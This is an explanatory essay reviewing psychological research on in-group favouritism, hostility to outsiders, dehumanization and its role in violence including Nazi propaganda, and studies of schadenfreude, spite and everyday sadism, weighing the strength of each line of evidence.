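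People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners and unidentified strangers in all 42 countries that Romano and colleagues studied, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and they found no link between its size and the rule of law, religiosity or exposure to disease. Differences between people in the same country were nearly ten times as large as differences between countries, so you can predict very little about how biased a particular person is from their nationality. Most of the money was hypothetical, but some participants in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and were no less biased.

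These results are strong evidence that favouritism is widespread. They provide less evidence about hostility, because players in a prisoner's dilemma can refuse to help a foreigner but can't make the foreigner poorer. Romano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend games in which players can impose losses on outsiders.

The line between insiders and outsiders is also less sharp than the two-group experiments suggest. The University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026) reports that people in a 25-country study were more willing to share with foreigners who seemed more similar to themselves. Someone might treat a neighbouring country's citizens almost as insiders and care much less about people on another continent.

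### Giving people a harmless way to help

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed a game in which players could help their own group with or without hurting another. It is usually played by two groups of three. Each player gets some money and can keep it, put it into a pool that benefits their own group, or put it into another pool that benefits their group equally but also takes money from every member of the other group.

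Both pools cost the player the same and help insiders the same amount, so the player's only reason to prefer one is their attitude to outsiders. A player with a positive γ should use the peaceful pool, and one with a negative γ should use the harmful pool. In the original experiment, almost all contributions went to the peaceful pool. When Halevy and colleagues later had groups play repeatedly, adding the peaceful pool significantly reduced conflict between them. Evidently, many players who would have hurt the other group if there were no peaceful pool were just trying to help their own.

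However, De Dreu and colleagues count more than 20 experiments with the game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, and people generally contribute to both pools, though less and more variably to the harmful one. Contributing to the harmful pool costs people money and helps insiders no more than contributing to the peaceful pool would. Some of these contributions may be mistakes, and some may come from people who would hurt anybody, since a minority also destroy strangers' money in games without groups. But together they are reasonable evidence of limited but real hostility in quite different societies.

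Hostility also shows up in what people decline to do. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Hostility played a larger part when players could express it by avoiding helping the other side than when they could express it only by taking the other side's money, especially when enmity between the groups was strong. The formula can't explain this, because it gives −10γ both for failing to give an outsider 10 and for taking 10 from them. Evidently many people who won't injure a rival will still deliberately avoid helping one. A powerful person with that attitude could do great damage just by withholding help.

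Gershon and Fridman, quoted in Bownds (2022), *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, found that people would rather impose an equal or greater loss on their own group than support an opposing one. Taken literally, the formula implies that anyone who would take a pound from an insider rather than give a pound to an outsider has a γ below −α, meaning they want outsiders to lose even more than they want insiders to gain. Hatred that strong would be hard to reconcile with the small sums in the harmful pool. More plausibly, people refuse to do anything that looks like supporting the enemy, however much that hurts their own group, and the formula leaves out what an act means to the person doing it.

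Halevy's game gives players no way to help everybody. The experiments in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) include that option. Players could turn each unit of their money into 1 euro for themselves, 50 cents for every member of their own group, including themselves, or 25 cents for every member of both groups. In one version, the payment to their own group also cost each outsider 25 cents.

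Aaldering and colleagues found that players preferred to help their own group rather than everyone. Players classed as prosocial, because they generally gave weight to others' payoffs, helped their own group as long as it didn't hurt the other group. More self-interested players helped their own group whether it hurt outsiders or not. The researchers found no sign that either sort of player wanted to widen the gap between the groups.

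### How common each attitude is

Most of these studies compare how a person treats an insider with how they treat an outsider, and take the difference as a sign of bias. By this measure, a selfish person who gives nothing to either looks impartial. To avoid this problem, Böhm and colleagues measured altruism and parochialism separately. They measured altruism with six decisions in which participants divided money between themselves and an insider. For parochialism, they used six more in which participants divided money between an insider and an outsider and kept none of it.

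People fall into four types based on their answers about the two groups. A universalist divides the money evenly or gives the two people as much as possible in total. A weakly parochial person gives the insider as much as possible and disregards the outsider. A strongly parochial person accepts less for the insider to leave the outsider much worse off. A xenial person favours the outsider at the insider's expense. In the formula, γ is near zero for weak parochialism and clearly negative for strong parochialism.

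Across five studies with 1,121 people, Böhm and colleagues collected 2,156 pairs of scores, some of them from the same people on different occasions or about different groups. Four combinations made up 94% of the total:

| | Mostly self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist | 8% | 43% |
| Weakly parochial | 29% | 14% |

All the remaining combinations, including every strongly parochial one, made up the other 6%. By this measure, just over half the responses were impartial, most of the rest showed indifference to outsiders, and active hostility was rare. These percentages apply only to the samples and opponents studied. A small minority can still matter if its members start the fights.

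The first study tested the measure on German students, with business and engineering as the groups. When retested two weeks later, about 80% of the students were still the same type on each scale. Altruism and parochialism were separate traits, but more altruistic students tended to be less parochial (altruism and impartiality had a correlation of 0.54). A similar relationship appeared among the football fans and in both American samples.

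In the second study, 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played a game in which the only way to help fellow fans was to take money from the other club's fans. The more parochial players contributed more to this conflict. Among equally parochial players, the more altruistic ones also contributed more. They did so to help fellow fans, but it harmed the rival fans. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden, 2015) had also reported that prosocial people were more willing to make sacrifices in a group conflict, based on an experiment with 95 participants.

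In the third study, 425 supporters of the Democratic and Republican parties played Halevy's game, which also has a peaceful pool. Altruism was now linked mainly to peaceful contributions. Among people with the same level of parochialism, it still predicted slightly larger contributions to the harmful pool, but that link was only about a quarter as strong. Since more altruistic players were usually less parochial, the two tendencies would have partly offset each other. Altruism, parochialism, age and gender together accounted for only 4% of the variation in harmful contributions, compared with 12% among the football fans.

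The last two studies looked at serious conflicts. In one, 100 of 111 Nyangatom herders in Ethiopia were weakly parochial towards a hostile neighbouring people. They gave everything they could to another Nyangatom, but didn't reduce that person's share just to hurt an enemy. Near the border, 54% had been involved in violence in the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior. People can evidently take part in deadly fighting without showing a preference for hurting outsiders whatever the sacrifice, though dividing a few coins is very different from facing a raider.

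The fifth study asked 236 Americans about five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. Each participant then divided money in the pairing they thought involved the most conflict and in the one they thought involved the least. Participants were only slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pairing (d = 0.14). *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2025) points out that one person could be hostile to people of another nationality and well disposed to people of another religion. γ can therefore vary within one person, depending on which groups are involved.

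### Expecting something back, or belonging

Psychologists have two main explanations of why people favour insiders. Bounded generalized reciprocity, a theory developed by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, holds that people do so because they depend on their group. Helping an insider earns them a good reputation, which later brings help from other members, not necessarily the person they helped. They therefore use group membership as a rule of thumb for where kindness will be rewarded. Social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, holds that people favour insiders for the sake of self-esteem. They think of themselves as members of groups, feel better when their group compares well with others, and so try to raise its standing.

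Whether people have a reason to hurt outsiders depends on why they favour insiders. If they want a good reputation among insiders, they have no reason to hurt outsiders unless insiders would reward it. If they want their group to come out ahead, making outsiders worse off works as well as making insiders better off.

De Dreu and colleagues think the evidence favours reciprocity. The bias is larger in games where people depend on each other, and in several experiments it grew when insiders could see what someone did. In 2021 Misch, Paulus and Dunham varied whom children and adults in Germany and the United States expected to work with later. Participants' bias towards their own minimal group shrank when they expected to cooperate with members of the other group. Aaldering and colleagues did not find anyone trying to widen the gap between groups, which also counts against social identity theory.

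But reciprocity can't fully explain the bias. In the 42-country study, participants made half of their decisions in private and half in public, knowing that the public ones would appear online under a pseudonym. They gave more in public, but favoured compatriots no more than in private. Perhaps a pseudonym puts too little of a person's reputation at stake, though it was enough to change how much people gave overall. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and those with higher expectations were more biased, which does fit the reciprocity explanation.

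Vyas, Diaz-Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) grouped 795 people by taste in paintings and compared how they shared money in dictator and ultimatum games (*The ingroup bias in dictator- and ultimatum games*). In a dictator game, one player decides alone how to split the money. In an ultimatum game, the other player can reject the proposed split, and then neither gets anything. Reciprocity theory predicts a stronger in-group bias in the ultimatum game, because the proposer depends on the other player. Vyas and colleagues found a much weaker one. Fear of rejection may have made proposers generous to everyone.

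Social identity theory also has direct support. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* reports that in a trust experiment with 3,236 people, those who identified more strongly with their nation favoured compatriots more. People who already trust their compatriots may come to feel more attached to their nation, so the correlation doesn't show that identity causes the bias. On balance, expecting something in return explains a good part of favouritism, especially when people depend on each other, but a smaller part remains when there is nothing to gain and nobody is watching.

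### When favouritism turns into hostility

Threat is the best-supported trigger for harming outsiders. De Dreu and colleagues describe several experiments in which people spent more on harming another group when that group could harm theirs. In some, players could strike first. Mifune and colleagues found that players did so more out of fear than spite, and another team concluded that such attacks were mainly defensive. Two groups that wish each other no harm could therefore still fight if each expects the other to attack.

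**Retaliation** can then keep a conflict going. In the ultimatum game, Vyas and colleagues' participants were quicker to reject low offers from outsiders than from insiders, although each rejection cost both players money. Real hostility between groups can make this worse. De Dreu and colleagues describe a study in which male football fans with more testosterone were more likely to turn down even fair offers from fans of a rival team, giving up money to hurt someone who had done nothing wrong in the game. This correlation doesn't show that testosterone caused the behaviour.

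**Other people's example** also affects whether people harm outsiders. In 2018 Michal Bauer and colleagues published an experiment with adolescents in a part of Slovakia with a history of hostility towards the Roma minority. After seeing what their peers had done, participants could pay to destroy somebody else's money. When the peers had been peaceful, participants treated Roma and members of their own ethnic group alike. But the tendency to copy destructive peers was more than twice as strong when the victims were Roma. If the researchers had shown everyone peaceful peers, they might have concluded that there was no ethnic hostility.

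Groups may also reward members for aggression. De Dreu and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded others for being hawkish towards outsiders and chose leaders who had paid to harm outsiders. Someone with no wish to hurt anyone might then do so to gain standing in the group. This fits the theory of reciprocity, except that people are seeking a reputation for fighting rather than for sharing.

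People can attack another group without hostility or fear. In another set of experiments, one group could attack another to take its money. Members contributed more to the attack after a bonding ritual or when they could punish those who didn't join in. Attacks also became more intense and more successful when players risked losing whatever they hadn't invested. Spending on defence didn't rise in the same way. An attacker may have a γ of zero and just want the money, and wouldn't necessarily stop if the victims were plainly harmless.

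Conditions outside the laboratory can bring out or restrain these tendencies. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025), studied two rural communities in Colombia where Afrocolombians live alongside the indigenous Emberá. One community lies on the boundary between the two peoples' territories, and Afrocolombians are more prominent in the other. The researchers recorded who shared food and money with whom, and used games to measure how willing people were to help, exploit or harm others in their own community.

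The two communities differed in how far people combined loyalty to their own group with hostility to the other, and in how unequal they thought the two groups were. A comparison of only two places can't establish that perceived inequality caused the difference, but it does show that the same two peoples don't behave alike everywhere. Ross and Pisor conclude that parochial altruism is not universal and that fairer treatment would probably reduce conflict. They also cite Saumitra Jha's finding that former medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other places, despite being more mixed. Jha argues that this was because both Hindus and Muslims in the ports had profited from trade and had built lasting institutions to protect it.

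## Does seeing others as less than human cause cruelty?

People who could gain by hurting an outsider often hold back, partly because they feel for the victim. According to the dehumanization hypothesis, they show this restraint only toward those they see as fully human. Someone who sees a neighbouring people as vermin might drive them off their land with little or no guilt.

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2019) divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that people see the victims of violence between groups as similar to animals or objects. The second is that seeing victims this way weakens people's natural reluctance to harm them. The usual examples come from genocides. Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and lice, and a Rwandan radio station called Tutsis cockroaches.

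In an early experiment published by Albert Bandura and colleagues in 1975, participants acting as teachers chose stronger electric shocks for a group of students if the experimenter had described the group in dehumanizing terms. But one description was "a rotten, animalistic bunch", and people may be harsher towards anyone they have heard is rotten. Much of the later research tests whether seeing people as less than human causes any harm beyond what disliking them causes.

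### Measuring dehumanization

When the psychologist Nick Haslam asked people about human characteristics, they said that traits such as civility, rationality and moral sensibility distinguish humans from other species, and that traits such as warmth, emotional depth and openness are typical of humans. Haslam inferred two forms of dehumanization. In the animalistic form, people see others as coarse, childlike or out of control. In the mechanistic form, they see others as cold and rigid, like machines.

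People can deny a group one kind of human trait without denying it the other. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which Italians saw Haitians as lacking uniquely human traits and Japanese people as lacking typically human ones. In both cases, the Italians who denied the group more of these traits were less willing to help its earthquake victims.

These measures are subtle, because participants only rate traits and never have to call anyone less than human. To find out how many people would do so openly, Kteily and colleagues showed participants the popular drawing of human evolution, in which a stooping, ape-like ancestor turns by stages into an upright modern human. They then asked participants to rate how evolved various groups were, from 0 to 100. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation With Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau*,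 the two psychologists acknowledge that the drawing misrepresents evolution, but say that it captures what ordinary people mean by "advanced".

Many participants ranked groups this way. According to Northwestern University's *How Americans See Muslims* (2015), 1,065 Americans rated Muslims about 12 to 15 points lower than Americans, and a smaller British sample rated them over 20 points lower. Kteily and colleagues found that ratings predicted hostile attitudes even among people with similar levels of prejudice. Blatant dehumanization rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and an attack in Woolwich, London, but subtle dehumanization did not. People who dehumanized more were also more likely to support torture and violent retaliation. The rise after the attacks suggests that anger or fear can lead people to rate a group lower, so dehumanization did not necessarily come before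 support for retaliation.

A low rating can also mean several things. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* (2021) sorted Americans' explanations of their ratings into four kinds. Some people regarded illegal immigrants as less than human, some thought the immigrants deserved to suffer, some simply disliked them, and some had misunderstood the scale or changed their minds. People who thought the immigrants deserved to suffer gave them higher humanity ratings than people who simply disliked them.

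Brain imaging seemed to offer a way to study dehumanization without relying on people's own explanations. In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske showed participants photographs of homeless people and people addicted to drugs. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with thinking about other minds, was less active than when participants saw images of their own group. Harris and Fiske took this as a sign that people may fail to consider the minds of those they find disgusting. However, reduced activity does not mean the region was inactive. Harriet Over also objects that people often condemn drug users because of the thoughts and feelings they attribute to them. It is hard to call an addict selfish without assuming that the addict wants things and makes choices. The scans also cannot show whether participants would hurt the people in the photographs.

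### Can people hate an enemy they see as an animal?

Over argues that comparisons with animals are poor evidence of how people see their enemies. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Nazi writers who called Jews parasites also called them swindlers, thieves and traitors, sometimes in the same text, and those terms apply only to people.

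The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Kate Manne argue that cruelty can depend on seeing the victim as human. Calling a person a rat is humiliating because both sides know that the person isn't one. Torturers who make prisoners grovel rely on the prisoners' capacity for shame, and anyone who enjoys a victim's suffering must believe that the victim can suffer. Revenge, too, seems to require someone who can deserve it. Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and described it as punishment for women who had preferred other men. Rodger was enraged because he knew that women could love and choose. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), Manne thinks that dehumanization theorists exaggerate how much recognising people as human makes us treat them decently.

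Supporters of the hypothesis reply that critics are attacking a version hardly anyone believes, which Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) call a straw man in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, argue that people dehumanize others by degrees, judging them to be poor examples of a human being rather than members of another species. On this view, a propagandist could credit an enemy with great cunning and still dehumanize them by thinking they had no conscience. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also object that the argument about insults is nearly unfalsifiable, because it treats even a direct comparison of people to rats as evidence that the speaker sees them as human.

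They concede that many researchers have assumed, without testing it, that people care about anyone in whom they recognise a human-like mind. Rodger is a counterexample. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over replies that the theories contradict one another. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith writes of people conceiving of others as subhuman creatures, while Vaes and colleagues say that no psychological account involves a complete denial of humanity. The milder version is easier to believe but harder to test. If people can dehumanise a group while attributing intelligence, malice and guilt to it, researchers need to specify in advance which characteristics people must deny the group for their restraint to supposedly weaken.

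Florence Enock and colleagues tested the milder version in 2021. In a questionnaire made up mostly of admirable human traits, anyone who dislikes a group will give it low marks, and may seem to be denying its humanity. They tried to separate dislike from dehumanization by including traits such as jealousy and spite, which are distinctively human but unpleasant. Vaes (2023) reports in *Dehumanization after all* that they found no significant dehumanization of outsiders in any experiment. Vaes replies that most earlier studies had already balanced good and bad traits, or adjusted their results for the difference.

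Research on punishment has led to a similar disagreement. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013) reported that people who saw an offender as less human recommended harsher sentences, and that neither outrage nor dislike explained this. But *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) found in six studies that punishment depended on how many bad qualities people saw in the offender, rather than on how human the offender seemed. Enock and Over (2023) similarly concluded in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* that animal insults seem to do harm by making their targets appear unpleasant.

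These findings are a serious problem for trait questionnaires. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026), by researchers who defend the concept, accepts that such questionnaires can mislead. For example, adults attribute fewer "human" traits to children, but not because they doubt that children are human. The findings are less damaging to the evolution scale, on which respondents rate human status directly.

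### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argued in their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the attackers think it is right or even required of them. Their examples include gangs defending their territory, suicide bombers, and brothers who kill a sister to restore the family's honour. These examples are good evidence that such violence is common, but they can't establish that it accounts for most violence, partly because people who attack out of greed or temper also like to say that the victim deserved it.

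If Fiske and Rai are right, dehumanization should matter only for some kinds of harm. A factory owner who profits from dangerous working conditions may find it easier not to think about the workers' feelings. But someone taking revenge wants the victim to feel the punishment and understand what it is for, so seeing the victim as mindless would defeat the purpose.

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this with five experiments on American volunteers. They defined dehumanization as failing to see that someone can plan, feel pain, love or hate. In the first two experiments, they measured the correlation between how much humanity people saw in the victims and how much they approved of harming them. A negative correlation means that people who saw less humanity approved more.

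| What Rai and colleagues measured | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation between perceived humanity and approval | −0.39 (sweatshops and animal experiments) | −0.01 (executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers) |
| 2. The same correlation for drone strikes | −0.34 (Iraqi civilians die) | 0.11 (terrorists die) |
| 3. Willingness to break a man's thumb, from 1 to 7 | 4.64 if he is just "a man", 3.90 if described as a person | 4.04 if just "a man", 4.13 if described |
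| 4. Perceived humanity of a stranger, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 after imagining hurting them, 4.46 otherwise | 3.98 after imagining hurting them, 3.78 otherwise |
| 5. The same, with the stranger asleep | 2.99 after imagining hurting them, 2.85 otherwise | 3.60 after imagining hurting them, 2.98 otherwise |

In the third experiment, participants imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read that he was called John, was 29, and was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. The others learned only that he was a man. The personal description made people less willing to hurt him for money but did not affect their willingness to hurt him as punishment.

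The fourth experiment tested instead whether expecting to hurt someone changes how people see them. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 saw the stranger as less human than participants who did not imagine doing any harm. Those who imagined doing it to punish an evil person saw the victim as slightly more human, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger and statistically clear in the fifth experiment, in which the victim was asleep and so seemed less human to begin with. People may therefore see a victim as more human when they need someone to blame.

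The results support a link between dehumanization and harming people for gain, but they are weaker evidence that dehumanization plays no part in punishment. Only the third experiment changed how human the victim seemed and then measured willingness to hurt him, and the difference between the two motives was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). The less humanized victim was also described only as a man, which is much milder than regarding him as vermin. All the injuries were imaginary, and participants earned 25 cents each for completing a questionnaire.

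Genocide involves both kinds of motive, often in different people. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims more than it inflamed Nazi officials. On this view, dehumanization is most dangerous in bystanders, who don't want anyone to suffer but can tolerate it if they don't think too hard about the victims.

### Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust

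If dehumanization makes mass murder easier, it should increase before the killing begins. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for this increase in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, all in English translation. They extracted roughly 57,000 words about Jews and counted terms for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and for agency, such as "plan" and "think". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces went from more limited shootings to murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

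Experience words became rarer in the years before July 1941, while agency words hardly changed. Negative emotional language showed no trend, so the propaganda was not just becoming nastier in tone. Experience words became more common in passages about other subjects in the same documents. These results fit the idea that propagandists increasingly ignored Jews' capacity to feel.

Agency words about Jews, including words about plans and evil, became more frequent once the mass murder had begun. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists had turned to demonizing Jews as intelligent but depraved, perhaps to give killers who felt revulsion a justification for what they were doing. That interpretation is less well supported than the finding about experience, because agency words rose by almost the same amount in passages that were not about Jews, so much of the initial jump may reflect a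 general change in wartime writing. However, agency words about Jews held steady before July 1941 and may have crept up afterwards, whereas in the other passages they had been increasing before that date and then stopped.

Only 58 of the 210 months contained enough propaganda text to analyse, and 81% of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person selected all the passages, and the changes were small. The regime was also persecuting Jews long before 1941, so the persecution could have shaped the propaganda as well as the other way round. Landry and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

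### Is dehumanization just strong dislike?

The largest reply to the critics is a set of studies in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025), which first combined 120 samples totaling 128,022 people. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with blatant dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. Among people with the same level of dislike, those one standard deviation higher in dehumanization were on average 0.30 standard deviations higher in support for violence. Dislike was almost unrelated to support for violence among people who dehumanized equally.

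That comparison somewhat understated the link between dislike and support for violence, since most of the studies had only asked whether people felt warm or cold towards a group. When researchers measured prejudiced attitudes instead, the correlation with support for violence was 0.33, nearly as high as for dehumanization. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples: Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. They asked about anger, contempt, disgust and hatred, and whether the other group was immoral or stupid, as well as about support for extreme violence, including war crimes and genocide. Even after they controlled for all these forms of dislike, dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample, most weakly among Hindus and most strongly among Ukrainians.

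Landry and colleagues then tested the critics' main objection by asking people who had placed the other group at 70 or below on the evolution scale whether they meant it. Of 1,180 people, 59% replied that the group was in some sense truly less than human, and 41% that they had been expressing some other attitude. Those who meant it supported violence more than the others did, even at the same levels of dislike and dehumanization. Over, Bloom and Manne are therefore right about a large minority of these answers, but wrong if they think such talk is always figurative.

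To test cause and effect, Landry and colleagues ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some saw an article and video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine or described disobeying orders. They dehumanized Russian soldiers less than people who saw nothing, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against those soldiers was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale. The fall in dehumanization accounted for more of this difference in support than any measure of dislike did. But the material also reduced dislike, and participants may simply have felt that guilty soldiers deserved less punishment. The experiment is good evidence that changing how people see an enemy can reduce their support for atrocities, but weaker evidence that seeing the enemy as more human causes the reduction. None of these studies measured violence.

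The results also seem to conflict with those of Rai and colleagues. In the combined studies, dehumanization was most strongly linked to support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral rules, the very people others most want to punish. Landry and colleagues explain that someone may feel morally obliged to destroy a group that seems evil by nature and incapable of reform.

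Much of the conflict comes from different definitions. Rai and colleagues asked whether people saw victims as able to think and feel, while Landry and colleagues asked whether people saw them as fully human. Someone who believes in demons thinks they have minds but are not human, and wants them destroyed. Ignoring a victim's mind probably makes it easier to harm them for gain, while seeing a group as depraved and subhuman may help people justify punishing it.

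### A general capacity and beliefs about particular groups

Some of this behaviour doesn't depend on any belief about a group. The people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 knew nothing else about the victim, yet the thought of the money made the victim seem less human. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* (2026) notes that people have blatantly dehumanized even the arbitrary out-groups that experimenters create. This suggests that people have a general capacity to overlook others' humanity, especially when it is inconvenient. But they don't necessarily do this to everyone who is different. In the same study, children showed no subtle dehumanization of other children who didn't conform to gender expectations.

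People may also dehumanize others even if they would reject dehumanization when asked. Petsko, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Blatant dehumanization in the mind's eye*, studied how Americans picture Arabs. Liberals gave less dehumanizing answers than conservatives when asked directly, but their mental images of Arabs could be just as dehumanizing.

The belief that a particular people is subhuman seems to develop from historical events. Among Landry and colleagues' participants, 71% of Ukrainians placed Russians at 70 or below on the evolution scale, but only 15% of Russians placed Ukrainians that low. Russia's invasion of Ukraine could plausibly explain this gap, but human nature can't, because both groups share it.

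Such beliefs can also weaken when people learn something new about the group. In an experiment in *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, participants learned either that the other side in a conflict saw the participants' group as human or that it saw them as less than human. Dehumanization of the other side averaged 3.30 in the first case and 5.56 in the second. The difference was smaller among people with more disturbing memories of war, so good news about an enemy may have less effect on people who have suffered more. Someone who stops seeing one enemy as less than human also keeps the general capacity to dehumanize, and could come to see another group the same way.

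## How common is pleasure in other people's suffering?

Dehumanization can leave people indifferent to a victim's suffering, but some people enjoy the suffering. This enjoyment can take several forms, most of them milder than sadism. Schadenfreude is pleasure at a misfortune one did not cause, such as a rival's missed penalty. People can also take pleasure in punishing wrongdoers. Spite is hurting someone even though it leaves oneself worse off, as when a man pays for a high fence mainly to spoil his neighbour's view. Sadism is a lasting tendency to enjoy others' suffering for its own sake, whoever the victim is.

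### Rivals and wrongdoers

In 2011 Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of keen Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees fans while they watched baseball plays. The fans enjoyed seeing the rival team fail, even against a third team, the Baltimore Orioles. At those moments, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards such as money. Fans with a stronger response said they were more likely to be aggressive towards a rival fan.

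The sample was small, and Cikara and colleagues had picked people with strong loyalties. When the Orioles beat the Yankees, that also helps the Red Sox, because all three teams play in the same division, so some of the fans' pleasure may have come from their own team's improved prospects. But few people who follow a sport or an election will be surprised by the result. Althaus and Baumann (2020) note in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that many people seem to enjoy their political opponents' minor mishaps, while only a few would enjoy watching torture.

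The mild pleasure and the severe one may still have something in common. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) introduced a questionnaire that measures schadenfreude and sadism separately. Participants then read short descriptions of someone coming to harm, and those with higher schadenfreude scores reported more pleasant feelings about the harm. Enjoying other people's misfortune in general goes further than enjoying a rival's defeat, but it doesn't require wanting to cause the misfortune.

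People who punish someone also want that person to suffer, and they have a reason for wanting it. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues had men play a game in which one player could trust another with money. The experimenters multiplied whatever he sent, and the second player could return a fair share or keep everything. If the second player kept everything, the first had a minute to decide on a punishment while a scanner recorded his brain activity. The dorsal striatum, another part of the brain's reward system, was more active when he could really take money from the cheat than when the punishment was only symbolic. Men with more activity there when punishment was free also tended to spend more on it when it cost them money, which fits the idea that they were paying for satisfaction.

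Something similar happens when people retaliate against someone who has insulted them. In ISRA's *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, the psychologist David Chester describes a brain-imaging study in which participants retaliated against a person who had repeatedly provoked them. The more aggressive they were, the more active their reward circuitry was. Participants who used the prefrontal cortex to control that response were less aggressive. Chester compares the pleasure to that of eating chocolate. This comparison may go too far, since reward circuitry also responds when people expect or want something, and people can badly want revenge and then not enjoy it.

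In a 2008 study, Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert let some players punish a cheat who had exploited the group. People expected punishment to make them feel better, but those who punished felt worse afterwards than those who had no opportunity to, apparently because they kept thinking about the cheat. So the wish to see wrongdoers suffer may be more common, and last longer, than the pleasure of making them suffer.

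### Paying to make a stranger poorer

Spite is harder to explain when the victim has done nothing wrong. In 2009 the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh published an experiment in which two players each received some money and simultaneously decided how much of the other's to destroy. Neither could gain any money by doing so. When players had no reason to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

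Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann followed this in 2011 with a version played only once, so nobody could retaliate. A player could give up a small sum to destroy five times as much of a stranger's money. In one condition, the victim would know who was responsible. In another, the computer sometimes destroyed money at random, so the victim could never be sure. Fewer than one player in ten destroyed money in the first condition, but about a quarter did in the second.

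We can estimate how strong this motive must be with the formula that Böhm and colleagues use for preferences between groups. Suppose a player gives up £1 to take £5 from the stranger, and puts a weight of γ on the stranger's payoff. The act is worth −1 − 5γ pounds to the player, which is above zero only if γ is below −0.2, meaning that the player values each pound the stranger loses at more than 20 pence. This hostility is mild, since most of these players would presumably stop if it cost them much more, but it is directed at someone they knew nothing about.

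The players may not have acted out of spite. Some may have expected to lose money to the other side and destroyed some of theirs to avoid ending up behind. Others may have been curious, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to do something, since the only other choice was to leave the money alone. But these motives don't easily explain why destruction became so much more common when victims couldn't identify the culprit. Evidently a fair number of people have some taste for spite, and shame restrains them much less when nobody can see what they do.

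But destroying a few coins does not show that anyone enjoys another person's suffering. The victim is in another room and loses only a little money, and the destroyer never sees a reaction. Researchers who study sadism have therefore tried to observe more direct harm and to ask participants how much they enjoyed it.

### Insects, noise and the pleasure of hurting

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. The students chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill were given a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They were to drop in the bugs, force down the lid and grind them up. The machine made a convincing crunch,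 but a hidden barrier kept the bugs unharmed.

Of the 71 students with usable data, 19 chose to kill insects, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure the ice water. More than half chose one of the two insect jobs, far too many for the choice alone to identify sadists. The link between these choices and a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", is more informative. Each standard deviation increase in score roughly doubled the odds of a crueller choice, even after Buckels and colleagues allowed for gender, fear of bugs and other dark traits. Disgust didn't explain the link either, since sadism scores were unrelated to how easily the students felt disgust. With so few participants, however, the true effect could have been anywhere from slight to very large.

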